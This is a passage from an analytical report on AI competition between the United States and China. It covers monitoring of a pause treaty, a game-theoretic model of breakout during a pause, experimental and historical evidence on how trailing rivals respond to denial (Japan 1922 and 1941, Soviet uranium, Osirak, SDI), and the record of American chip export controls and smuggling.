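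Daley warns that better monitoring technology may not solve this. AI that can spot a forbidden training run in a stream of data can also use that data to work out a laboratory's schedule. The follower responds by releasing less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, and critics in the leader's country use that doubt to demand more access. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that separate proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what they have collected. No one yet knows whether such systems would work against a hostile state.

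A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), takes nearly the opposite approach. Its monitoring body would pass all declarations and inspection results to the United States and China unfiltered, so each could check the other's compliance itself. This would make cheating harder, but it would show the United States in detail what China cannot make. Limiting only what outsiders can already see would be safer for the follower. Coe and Vaynman point out that the most successful arms control between the world wars covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

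### An agreement with a clock

How much monitoring an agreement needs also changes over time. In Gan's agreement game, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause work on capabilities while continuing safety research. Either can secretly resume, which is called a breakout. Before the cost of monitoring, the payoffs are:

- 2.5 for each country if both pause
- 3.2 for a country that breaks out without an answer from its rival
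- 0.6 for a country that waits while its rival breaks out
- 1.0 for each country if both race

Gan chose the underlying values for illustration. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Mutual pausing is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and mutual racing is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

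Let m be the average number of times per month that monitoring would discover an ongoing breakout, and w the response window in months. If monitoring finds the breakout within that window, the other country restarts and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The agreement then has to satisfy two bounds:

1. To deter a breakout, m must be at least 0.383/w. The 0.383 is ln(2.2/1.5), where 2.2 is what an unanswered breakout gains over racing and 1.5 is what cooperation gains over racing.
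2. To be worth paying for, m can be at most 0.0556. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating.

Both are possible only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, so the window is long enough. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later would catch up faster.

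| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Value of cooperating after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The countries can sustain cooperation until month 18.9. After that, deterring a breakout costs so much that each country would rather race, even though the visible gap between them hasn't changed. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents any agreement. If the leader needs a month to restart after discovering a breakout, cooperation ends at month 14.8. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a five-year pause.

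The game's monitoring cost covers resources but not the danger of exposing weaknesses, which matters for a follower that fears denial. Under Gan's formulas, no agreement can start if monitoring costs either country more than 47m. If the danger of exposure raised the follower's monitoring cost by about three-quarters, it would refuse an agreement from the start.

The date also depends on what counts as a successful breakout. Gan assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive, although the leader could still restart and finish first. At the start of the pause, monitoring just strong enough to deter a breakout would catch one in time in only 32% of cases. Such monitoring deters a breakout by making cheating a poor gamble, so it offers little protection against a government that misjudges the odds.

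A bargain is also harder to sustain when racing is very dangerous. If a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, as in Gan's simulations, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, and the follower knows it. Safety research during the pause eventually lowers the danger enough to make the leader's threat to race believable. In this case, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

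### How denial affects the clock

In this game, a follower with less computing power is easier to make an agreement with because it depends more on diffusion. The calibrated follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. To make the two countries more alike, Gan raises the follower's own research and reduces diffusion to match, which keeps the follower's starting speed the same. Cooperation ends at month 8.0 when the follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace, and at month 2.5 when it runs at 42%. A follower that keeps up entirely through its own research catches up too quickly for any agreement to start.

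This counts against the view that parity makes agreement easier, and in favour of chip controls. But those results leave the two countries with an equal share of control if they race. An embargo would probably improve the leader's odds as well as slow the follower, and better odds for the leader shorten the agreement considerably:

| Leader's share of control in a race | Follower's payoff from cooperating | Follower's payoff from racing | Response window needed (months) | Last month of cooperation |
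|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.00 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| 55% | 2.32 | 0.88 | 8.94 | 10.8 |
| 60% | 2.14 | 0.76 | 11.15 | 2.9 |

The follower's gain from cooperating instead of racing falls only from 1.50 to 1.38. But an unanswered breakout is still worth 3.2, so the advantage of breaking out over cooperating grows from 0.70 to 1.06. Deterring the follower therefore takes closer monitoring, yet the follower is willing to accept less of it. At 65%, the same formulas give a required window of about 13.5 months, and the agreement could not start.

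Gan notes that a wider lead and better odds for the leader would have opposite effects on how long cooperation lasts, but doesn't link them in the model. The published dates roughly indicate the trade-off. Suppose an embargo cut the follower's own research from 27% of the leader's pace to 13%, with diffusion making up the difference. If the odds in a race stayed even, the last month of cooperation would move from month 8.0 to month 18.9. If the leader's chance of winning rose to 55%, cooperation would last until month 10.8, still a small improvement. At 60%, it would end at month 2.9, so the embargo would have shortened the agreement.

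Much better odds for the leader also bring back its commitment problem. With these payoffs, a country responds to a breakout only if it expects more than a third of the control in the race that follows. A follower that expects less would rather wait and accept defeat. The leader could then break out without fearing a response, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

### Terms that give the follower more

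The sharp fall to month 2.9 depends on Gan's assumption that each country gets the same share of control under the agreement as it would expect from a race. A follower with a 40% chance of winning therefore gets 40% of the control if both countries comply, though the leader could offer more.

If the leader would get 60% in a race but agrees to an equal split, cooperation is worth 2.5 to the follower, compared with 0.76 from racing, and a breakout is less tempting. Under Gan's formulas, the follower then needs a response window of only about 7.2 months, and cooperation lasts until about month 17.

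Conceding an equal split lowers the leader's payoff only slightly. At the start of the pause, a 60–40 agreement is worth about 1.58 to the leader after accounting for monitoring, and an equal split is worth about 1.51. The leader's share is smaller, but the follower no longer needs such close monitoring, which nearly makes up the difference. The equal-split agreement also lasts more than a year longer.

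This generosity has a limit, because a smaller share makes the leader more tempted to break out. If the follower's share rises above about 53%, no level of monitoring both deters the leader and is worthwhile for it. These results depend on the invented payoffs and on a 12-month window for discovering a breakout by the leader, but they suggest that a leader with good odds shouldn't insist on terms that fully reflect those odds.

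In practice, it is hard for the leader to hand over a further share of control. If it gives the follower chips, the follower can keep them, but they also speed up the follower's research and shorten the time it needs to break out. Access to the leader's models or to rented computing power is safer for the leader because it adds little to the follower's ability to break out, but it is less reliable for the follower because the leader can cut it off at any time.

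A compromise might be to put chips in data centres on the follower's territory, where inspectors from both sides could monitor their use. Plan A already calls for all training runs to take place in audited clusters. If the leader broke its promises, the follower could expel the inspectors and use the chips to rejoin the race. If the follower broke out first, the leader would at least notice quickly. The follower would still have to let inspectors see how well those data centres could run without foreign parts, and the leader would have to leave it with enough chips to make its threat to restart believable.

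## Whether trailing competitors give up, gamble or settle: contests and historical cases

The models so far assume that a follower works out its best move and makes it. Experiments and sports results show how far real competitors behave this way. But neither side can stop the other in any of these contests, so the evidence on denial has to come from governments that thought a rival might stop them.

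### Patent races in the laboratory

According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower stays in a race only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested a version of this with 94 people. Pairs raced to collect 16 points of knowledge for a prize of 20. In each round, a player could add 0, 1 or 2 points, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8. If both players added something, each got an extra point, which represents learning from a rival. In theory, a player two or more points behind should stop at once, and the leader should then continue at the cheaper speed of 1 point per round.

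Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time, but followers did not stop. In rounds when they were behind, players added an average of 0.84 points in long races and 0.96 in short ones, compared with about 1.5 for leaders and 1.7 for players who were level. (Some of these followers were only one point behind, where the theory allows them to keep trying.)

Followers learned to invest less as sessions went on. Their average investment fell from 1.10 in the first half to 0.95 in the second when sessions began with long races, and from 0.97 to 0.59 when they began with short ones. A government does not get ten practice races, so the first-half figures are probably the better guide to how it would behave.

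Earlier experiments also gave the theory mixed support. In Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), where luck affected progress, leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and races did not turn into monopolies as the gap widened. In *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (2010), Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. In most versions, one player gained a lasting lead, which fits the idea that followers become discouraged. Their 2008 working paper reports that investment was highest when rivals were close.

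Breitmoser and his co-authors also found that small changes in the numbers could reverse the theoretical prediction, while people's actual strategies changed much less. Real followers' behaviour would therefore probably change more gradually than the sharp thresholds in the worked example imply.

A follower's effort also depends on what it expects to gain by catching up. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, ran an experiment with 86 people in which the leader of each pair earned 200 points a round and the follower earned nothing. Players who were level split the 200 in one version and earned nothing in another. When drawing level would earn them nothing, followers invested 42% less if the game was likely to end soon, but only 20% less if it was likely to continue, because they could then hope to move ahead later. By analogy, an AI follower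 should be easier to discourage if it expects the race to finish soon than if it expects decades of competition.

### Who gambles in weightlifting

A competitor who is behind can also take bigger risks. Weightlifting shows this unusually well because lifters have to announce each weight before they attempt it. A heavier weight is a bigger gamble, since the lifter gains more by lifting it but is more likely to fail. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) analysed 41,550 observations of 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006.

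Lifters took more risk when they were behind, unless they were far behind. In sixth place they announced weights at least 1.8 kg heavier than they would have in first, a difference of about half the usual increase between attempts. (In simpler estimates, the difference was under 1 kg.) Below sixth place the effect shrank, and from 18th down lifters took no more risk than leaders. Risk-taking also jumped between third and fourth place, where the medals stop.

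This resembles the runners in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, who cut a corner if they are somewhat behind but not if they are far behind. It also fits the weaker result from the AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. However, *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* found no extra risk-taking among professional teams that were behind. The laboratory races therefore partly support the idea that trailing competitors drop out, and weightlifting provides fairly good evidence that they gamble when a prize is still within reach.

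There is less evidence on settling. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could agree to invest cooperatively. Players were more likely to cooperate if they started level than if one had a head start, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This gives some support to the parity view, but also some reason to doubt that a truce between equals would last to the end of a race.

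### Japan's smaller navy

In February 1922, after three months of talks in Washington, Japan agreed to limit its battleship tonnage to 60% of what the United States and Britain were each allowed. Its navy had wanted 70%. Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 1.5 times the size of the defending fleet. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70% and 1.67 times at 60%, so many officers believed the Americans could defeat Japan's navy at the lower ratio but not at the higher one.

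The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, led the delegation and was more worried about having no treaty. Sadao Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006), a study based on Japanese naval records, describes a message that Katō dictated during the conference. He reasoned that modern war took money and that only the United States could lend Japan enough, so Japan could not afford to fight the United States. An unlimited building race would leave Japan below 60%. The navy was already taking about a third of the national budget.

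Katō believed that the leader could keep Japan's navy inferior by building more ships, so he settled. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines. Japan might have got a little more, but American codebreakers had read the instructions that allowed its delegates to accept as little as 60%.

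The agreement lasted as long as people like Katō ran the navy. He died in 1923. His chief naval adviser at the conference, Katō Kanji (no relation), had opposed the ratio from the start and gathered a following among younger officers. After Japan accepted another set of limits in 1930, a nationalist shot the prime minister responsible. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936.

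The belief about denial had also changed. Japan had built nearly all the ships the treaties allowed, while the United States had not. In Asada's account, the officers in charge by 1934 had persuaded themselves that Japan could hold its own without a treaty, partly by leaping ahead with the giant battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi*. An American ship able to match them would have been too wide for the Panama Canal. The officers' forecast proved poor in 1940, when Congress approved a 70% expansion of the US Navy, as Katō Tomosaburō had feared.

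Japan settled for naval limits when its leaders thought the United States could outbuild them and left the treaty when they no longer thought so. That is good evidence that denial makes followers settle, but Japan may instead have accepted 60% because it was enough to control its own waters. The ban on new fortifications meant that an American fleet would have to fight thousands of miles from a proper base. Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) also stresses the political agreements over China and the Pacific that accompanied the naval limits. If this is right, the treaty lasted because each side got the security it wanted most, and it failed when Japan's ambitions in China grew.

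For AI, the first reading implies that the leader needs only to be convincingly stronger, while the second implies that the leader must also give the follower something that makes second place safe.

### Oil and the attack on Pearl Harbor

Nineteen years later, Japan again believed that the United States could stop it, and this time it attacked. The United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and the oil sales stopped within days.

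The evidence of what Japan's leaders believed is unusually good, because officials took notes at the conferences where they decided on war. Nobutaka Ike published translations in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967). At the end of July 1941, Admiral Nagano Osami, chief of the naval general staff, told the emperor that the navy's oil would last about two years, or 18 months if war broke out. In October he complained that the navy was burning 400 tons an hour while the politicians were still debating. Planners also expected the Japanese fleet's strength to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's in late 1941 to 30% in 1944, as the ships that Congress had approved came into service. Prime Minister Tōjō Hideki warned in November that if Japan did nothing, it would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years.

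Japan's decision to go to war is a nearly pure case of a closing window, because the embargo left it able to fight only for a limited time. The war was also a gamble, and Japan's own planners thought the odds were poor. When the emperor asked Nagano whether the navy could win as decisively as it had against Russia in 1905, Nagano replied that he was not even sure of winning. A government institute that simulated the war that August concluded that Japan would lose.

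Japan tried to bargain first. In November it offered to withdraw from southern Indochina if the United States restored trade and supplied oil. The United States replied by asking Japan to withdraw from all of Indochina and from China, where Japan had been fighting for four years. Less than two weeks later, Japanese aircraft bombed Pearl Harbor.

The follower, the leader and the basic belief were the same in 1922 as in 1941, but two things differed. In 1922 conceding meant a smaller navy and secure home waters, whereas in 1941 it meant giving up an empire. Japan also had no reason in 1922 to think it would be much weaker two years after signing. Followers that see a high chance of denial can evidently react in opposite ways, depending on how much they would lose by conceding and whether waiting weakens their position.

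Historians disagree about how much the embargo mattered. In *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987), Michael Barnhart traces the decision to officers who studied Germany's defeat in the First World War and concluded that Japan needed its own supplies of food, fuel and metals. On his account, dependence on American oil was pushing Japan to expand well before the embargo, and the attempt to escape that dependence brought the embargo on. Continued sales might have delayed the war, but they would also have given the Japanese fleet more fuel to fight it.

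Eri Hotta, in *Japan 1941* (2013), puts more weight on how the government worked. Several leaders privately expected defeat, but the army would not be the first to give up China and the navy would not admit it could not win. Each hoped the other would object to war. If she is right, Japan's leaders did not compare their options and choose the best gamble, and changing the payoffs would not reliably have changed their minds.

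It is also unclear whether Roosevelt meant to cut off the oil completely. He had earlier resisted an embargo because he thought it would drive Japan to seize the Dutch East Indies. Some historians argue that he intended to ration oil through licences, and that officials in Washington turned this into a total embargo by never releasing the money Japan needed to pay for the oil. Edward Miller's *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007) describes the financial side in detail. Whatever Roosevelt intended, Japan planned for a permanent cut-off. A leader trying to slow a follower may not control how severe the measure becomes, or how severe the follower thinks it is.

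### The uranium monopoly

After the Second World War, the United States, the leader in the nuclear race, was the side confident that it could hold back the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up the world's uranium through a joint American and British organisation, the Combined Development Trust. In December 1945 he reported that its members controlled about 97% of the output of the countries then producing uranium. He thought the Soviet Union would need up to 20 years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who had overseen the American effort, had estimated three or four years.

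In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for an international authority to own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, from the mines onwards. Violators would face swift punishment that no country could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and the American stocks destroyed before any system of control began. It abstained when the plan came to a vote that December, and the plan was never carried out.

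Gregg Herken argues in *The Winning Weapon* (1980) that Groves's confidence in a long American atomic monopoly influenced the Baruch Plan. Baruch consulted Groves, and a government that expects its monopoly to last for decades can risk offering terms that its rival is likely to refuse.

The Soviet leadership did not share this confidence. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which draws on Soviet documents and interviews, shows that the uranium shortage was real and that Moscow treated it as a problem to solve. In 1945 Soviet teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, thought this had saved about a year. Moscow also took over mines in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany and began to work poor ores in Central Asia. Groves had discounted ores of that quality, but a government willing to spend enough money and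 rely on forced labour could use them. Holloway also finds that Stalin did not expect the United States to start a war soon, so he had little fear that force would end the programme.

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. American intelligence had put the most probable date at mid-1953, and an estimate circulated the month after the test still gave that date.

The leader was so sure it could stop the follower that it offered little, and the follower kept building, as in the worked example where the two sides' estimates differ.

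Soviet behaviour does not fit the rest of that example, because a follower with little fear of denial would be expected to work carefully. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a grand scale and not to look for cheaper methods, and the project took terrible risks with its workers. In early 1949 its first plutonium reactor had to shut down because the metal casings around the uranium were failing. According to the historian Zhores Medvedev, the engineers could have discarded the fuel safely, but they did not have enough uranium for a second load. Workers instead salvaged the radioactive fuel, which Kurchatov helped to sort, and received very large doses of radiation.

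The uranium shortage therefore made the Soviet project less safe, but it didn't stop the project or convince Moscow that it could be stopped. Moscow was probably influenced most by the belief that an American monopoly was intolerable, which corresponds to very high enmity in the 2013 race model. A chip embargo could likewise make a follower's AI project less safe without stopping it, if it left the follower with too little computing power for both training and safety tests.

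The main rival interpretation is that American confidence made no difference to the outcome. Holloway argues that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Washington offered. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko emphasise the discovery of Soviet atomic spies in Canada, which made it very difficult politically for President Truman to share control with Moscow. On either account, there would have been no treaty even if the Americans had been less confident in their uranium monopoly. The case shows that a leader can be badly wrong about being able to deny a rival the bomb, but it is much weaker evidence that this mistake prevented an agreement.

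### Iraq after Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. The attack gave Iraq clearer proof than almost any other trailing competitor has had that a rival could stop it.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's research on the Iraqi programme draws on interviews with its scientists and on Iraqi sources that became available after 2003. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), she argues that before the attack Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no proper weapons programme. Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the attack, Saddam Hussein seriously pursued a bomb, and he released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead a secret programme.

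A large imported reactor was an easy target, so Jafar's team turned to enriching uranium in buildings that looked like ordinary factories. They chose a method that the Manhattan Project had used and the United States had later abandoned. It was inefficient, but Iraq could make much of the equipment itself from published designs. These choices suggest the Iraqis believed that Israel could destroy any site it found, but that they could hide most of the program.

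The second half of this belief was correct. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later found more than 20.

But hiding was slow. Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) describes years of poor management by a regime that could not tell whether its scientists were making progress. After almost a decade, Iraq had still not enriched enough uranium for a bomb. In August 1990, with war approaching, the leadership ordered a crash effort to make a single bomb within months by extracting uranium from reactor fuel that was under international inspection. The war interrupted this effort. Iraq acted as the worked example suggests a follower might, hiding while that seemed to work and rushing when it expected an attack before it could finish.

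Hal Brands and David Palkki offer a different reading in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), based on captured recordings and documents. They find that Saddam had been saying since the late 1970s that an Arab bomb would allow a conventional war against Israel. If he already wanted the weapon, the strike may have changed his method and urgency more than his aim. Defenders of the strike add that without it, Iraq might have had a working reactor and years of experience running it by the time it invaded Kuwait.

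Both sides can accept that the strike delayed one route and accelerated another, but they disagree about which effect was larger. Nobody can observe what Iraq would have done with Osirak intact. The secret programme ended only because Iraq lost the 1991 war over Kuwait and had to admit inspectors. For a leader considering bombing a data centre, the most relevant result is probably that outsiders knew less about the programme after the strike. They could visit the main Iraqi facility before 1981, but ten years later they did not know that most of the programme existed.

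### Missile defence and the 1987 treaty

In March 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a research programme meant to make nuclear missiles useless by shooting them down, partly from space. The Soviet Union had as many long-range missiles as the United States but was well behind in computing and electronics. If SDI had worked, it would have been an extreme form of denial, because the Soviet Union could have kept its missiles and still lost the ability to retaliate.

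Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) traces the Soviet reaction to SDI using the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee. At first Soviet leaders took the threat seriously. In 1985 the government approved a large package of its own missile-defence research, partly because the weapons industry saw a chance to get money for projects it already wanted. Soviet negotiators also refused to cut offensive weapons unless SDI was restricted. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to agreeing on enormous cuts, but the talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted SDI confined to the laboratory.

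Soviet scientists had concluded that decoys, extra warheads and attacks on the satellites could defeat a space-based defence at a fraction of its cost. The dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had just returned from internal exile, publicly compared SDI to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940. He urged the Soviet government to stop making other agreements depend on SDI.

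At the end of February 1987, Gorbachev offered to negotiate separately on intermediate-range missiles, which both sides had based in Europe. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December, while SDI continued. The treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States to destroy 846, with inspectors on each other's territory.

On Podvig's reading, the follower's fear that the leader could stop its missiles had blocked an agreement, and it signed once it believed the leader could not. This is the best historical support for the view that agreement needs a follower that cannot be stopped. It also shows that a follower can change its mind without any change in the balance of forces. Neither side's missiles or defences changed much between Reykjavik and the following February, but Moscow became willing to draw a different conclusion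 about them.

Many veterans of the Reagan administration hold the opposite view, that SDI led Moscow to negotiate. John Lewis Gaddis argues a version of this in *The Cold War* (2005), saying that the programme exploited Soviet backwardness in computer technology. Soviet leaders who knew they could not keep up had a reason to end the competition. On this reading, Gorbachev made concessions because he feared denial, or at least the expense of avoiding it.

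The timing supports Podvig's reading, because Gorbachev made the INF concession after his scientists had told him that cheap countermeasures would work. If fear of SDI had been driving him, he should have held out for limits on it. But he had other reasons to sign that neither reading captures. The treaty removed American Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes. He also wanted to cut military spending and regain the initiative after Reykjavik. The treaty would probably have appealed to him even if Reagan had never proposed SDI.

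### Belief, action and outcome

| Case | What the follower believed about denial | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1922 | The United States could outbuild it in any race | Accepted a 60% ratio | Limits lasted until 1936 |
| Japan, 1941 | Without American oil, its navy would be helpless in about two years | Attacked | Defeat in 1945 |
| Soviet Union, 1946 | Uranium was scarce but obtainable, and an American attack was unlikely | Kept building, with little regard for safety | A bomb in 1949 and no agreement |
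| Iraq, 1981 | Israel could destroy anything it could find | Hid its programme, then rushed in 1990 | No bomb before the 1991 war |
| Soviet Union, 1987 | Missile defence would not stop its missiles | Dropped its demand for limits on SDI | INF Treaty |

Five cases are too few to show how often each reaction occurs, and these five are not independent. Two involve Japan and two involve the Soviet Union, and the officers who resented the 1922 treaty helped shape the navy that attacked in 1941.

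These cases are also well known because something dramatic happened, while followers that quietly gave up attract less attention. Taiwan, for instance, ended a secret nuclear weapons programme in 1988 after the United States discovered it and applied pressure. Taiwan depended on American protection, so it had more reason to concede than a rival would. Even so, a list of famous cases probably understates how often denial works.

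The evidence of what each side believed also varies in quality. The Japanese conference records date from before the attack, when nobody knew how the war would end. Iraqi scientists gave many of their interviews decades later, when they knew what had happened and had reputations to protect. Historians also infer beliefs partly from actions. If the main evidence that Iraq feared another air strike is that it hid its programme, the hiding is not independent evidence of what that fear leads to.

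The biggest difference between these cases and AI is that the rivals in them did not share an accident risk. The Soviet government's haste harmed its reactor workers, but an accident there would not have destroyed the United States. None of these followers had to consider that its own rushed programme might kill everyone, including its leaders. If governments came to believe that advanced AI carries such a risk, a follower might be less willing to gamble than Japan or the Soviet Union was, and the leader would have more reason to pay it not to.

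## What chip controls have done and what Chinese actors appear to believe

China's leaders have not released records of their private discussions about AI like those historians could eventually read for Japan, Iraq and the Soviet Union. Outsiders have to infer what these leaders believe about American chip controls from their public statements and, more usefully, from what China buys, builds and rejects. Both kinds of evidence are easier to interpret with some idea of how well the controls have worked.

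### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) expanded them. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell these chips to Chinese companies' offices and subsidiaries abroad. BIS reminded exporters of this requirement in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

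BIS issued two more rules at the end of the Biden administration. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) revised the controls on foreign-made products and chipmaking equipment. In January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

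The Trump administration then stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and later allowed them again. In November 2025, BIS suspended for one year a rule that had extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025)). In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200.

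BIS put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Its default had been to refuse licences for such chips, but it would now judge each application separately. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The exporter also had to show that the exports would not make American customers wait longer, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips.

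The largest change since then came on 15 November 2026, when BIS released a rule on renting chips in other countries. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule, as BIS acknowledged in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equal to about 760 H200s, which is tiny compared with what frontier training uses. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

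### Smuggled and rented chips

Restricted chips have reached China in large numbers, but nobody has published a firm count. McGuire writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that finding the number was the most important purpose of the congressional hearings in December 2026, and that Huang could not or would not give it. When senators pressed him about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, Huang said he did not know at the time that it was doing so.

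Customs records provide some of the best public evidence of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, finds a similar mismatch with Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports.

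Much of the Taiwanese mismatch has an innocent explanation, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was first sent. The figures also include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Nanos and colleagues think many of the servers in the figures are AI servers, because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

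The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates the total at about a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip from 2022. The two estimates are compatible because 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly a million H100s at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking.

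The institute also estimates that legal purchases of American chips supply 18% of China's AI computing power, smuggling 22% and rented data centres abroad 23%. The remaining 37% or so comes from other sources, mostly Chinese chips. If these shares are right, smuggling and foreign rentals, which Washington is now trying to stop, together provide 45% of the total, far more than the legal sales that most of the political argument has been about.

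### How large the gap is

China makes few AI chips compared with the United States and its partners. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. David Feith, who favours the controls, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that puts Huawei's output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States.

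Data centres show the same gap. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) examines a site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest in China but has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity for such sites but too few chips to fill them, and Huawei's chips use more energy for the same work.

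Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projects how the gap might change. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including smuggled and rented chips. In the transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies. In the strict enforcement scenario, Washington stops smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdraws the H200 licences.

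| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Rhodium puts the 2027 gap in the second scenario at 6x without the stricter measures. The Institute for Progress shares give a rough check on the jump to 12x. If Chinese firms lost 45% of their computing power, a gap of 6x would become about 11x. In practice, though, smuggled chips already in China would keep working.

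Huang argues that controls push China to make its own chips. In these projections, even if strict enforcement guaranteed that Chinese production would grow quickly and a transactional policy guaranteed that it wouldn't, the gap in 2030 would be 5x under both policies. If the policies affected Chinese production less than that, the gap would be wider under strict enforcement. So unless Chinese production can grow faster than in Rhodium's optimistic case, Huang's argument doesn't make selling chips the better way to keep a lead in computing power. He may still be right about leverage, which falls as China makes more of its own chips.

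Rhodium Group thinks a muddle between the two policies is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree.

### Where the shortage hurts

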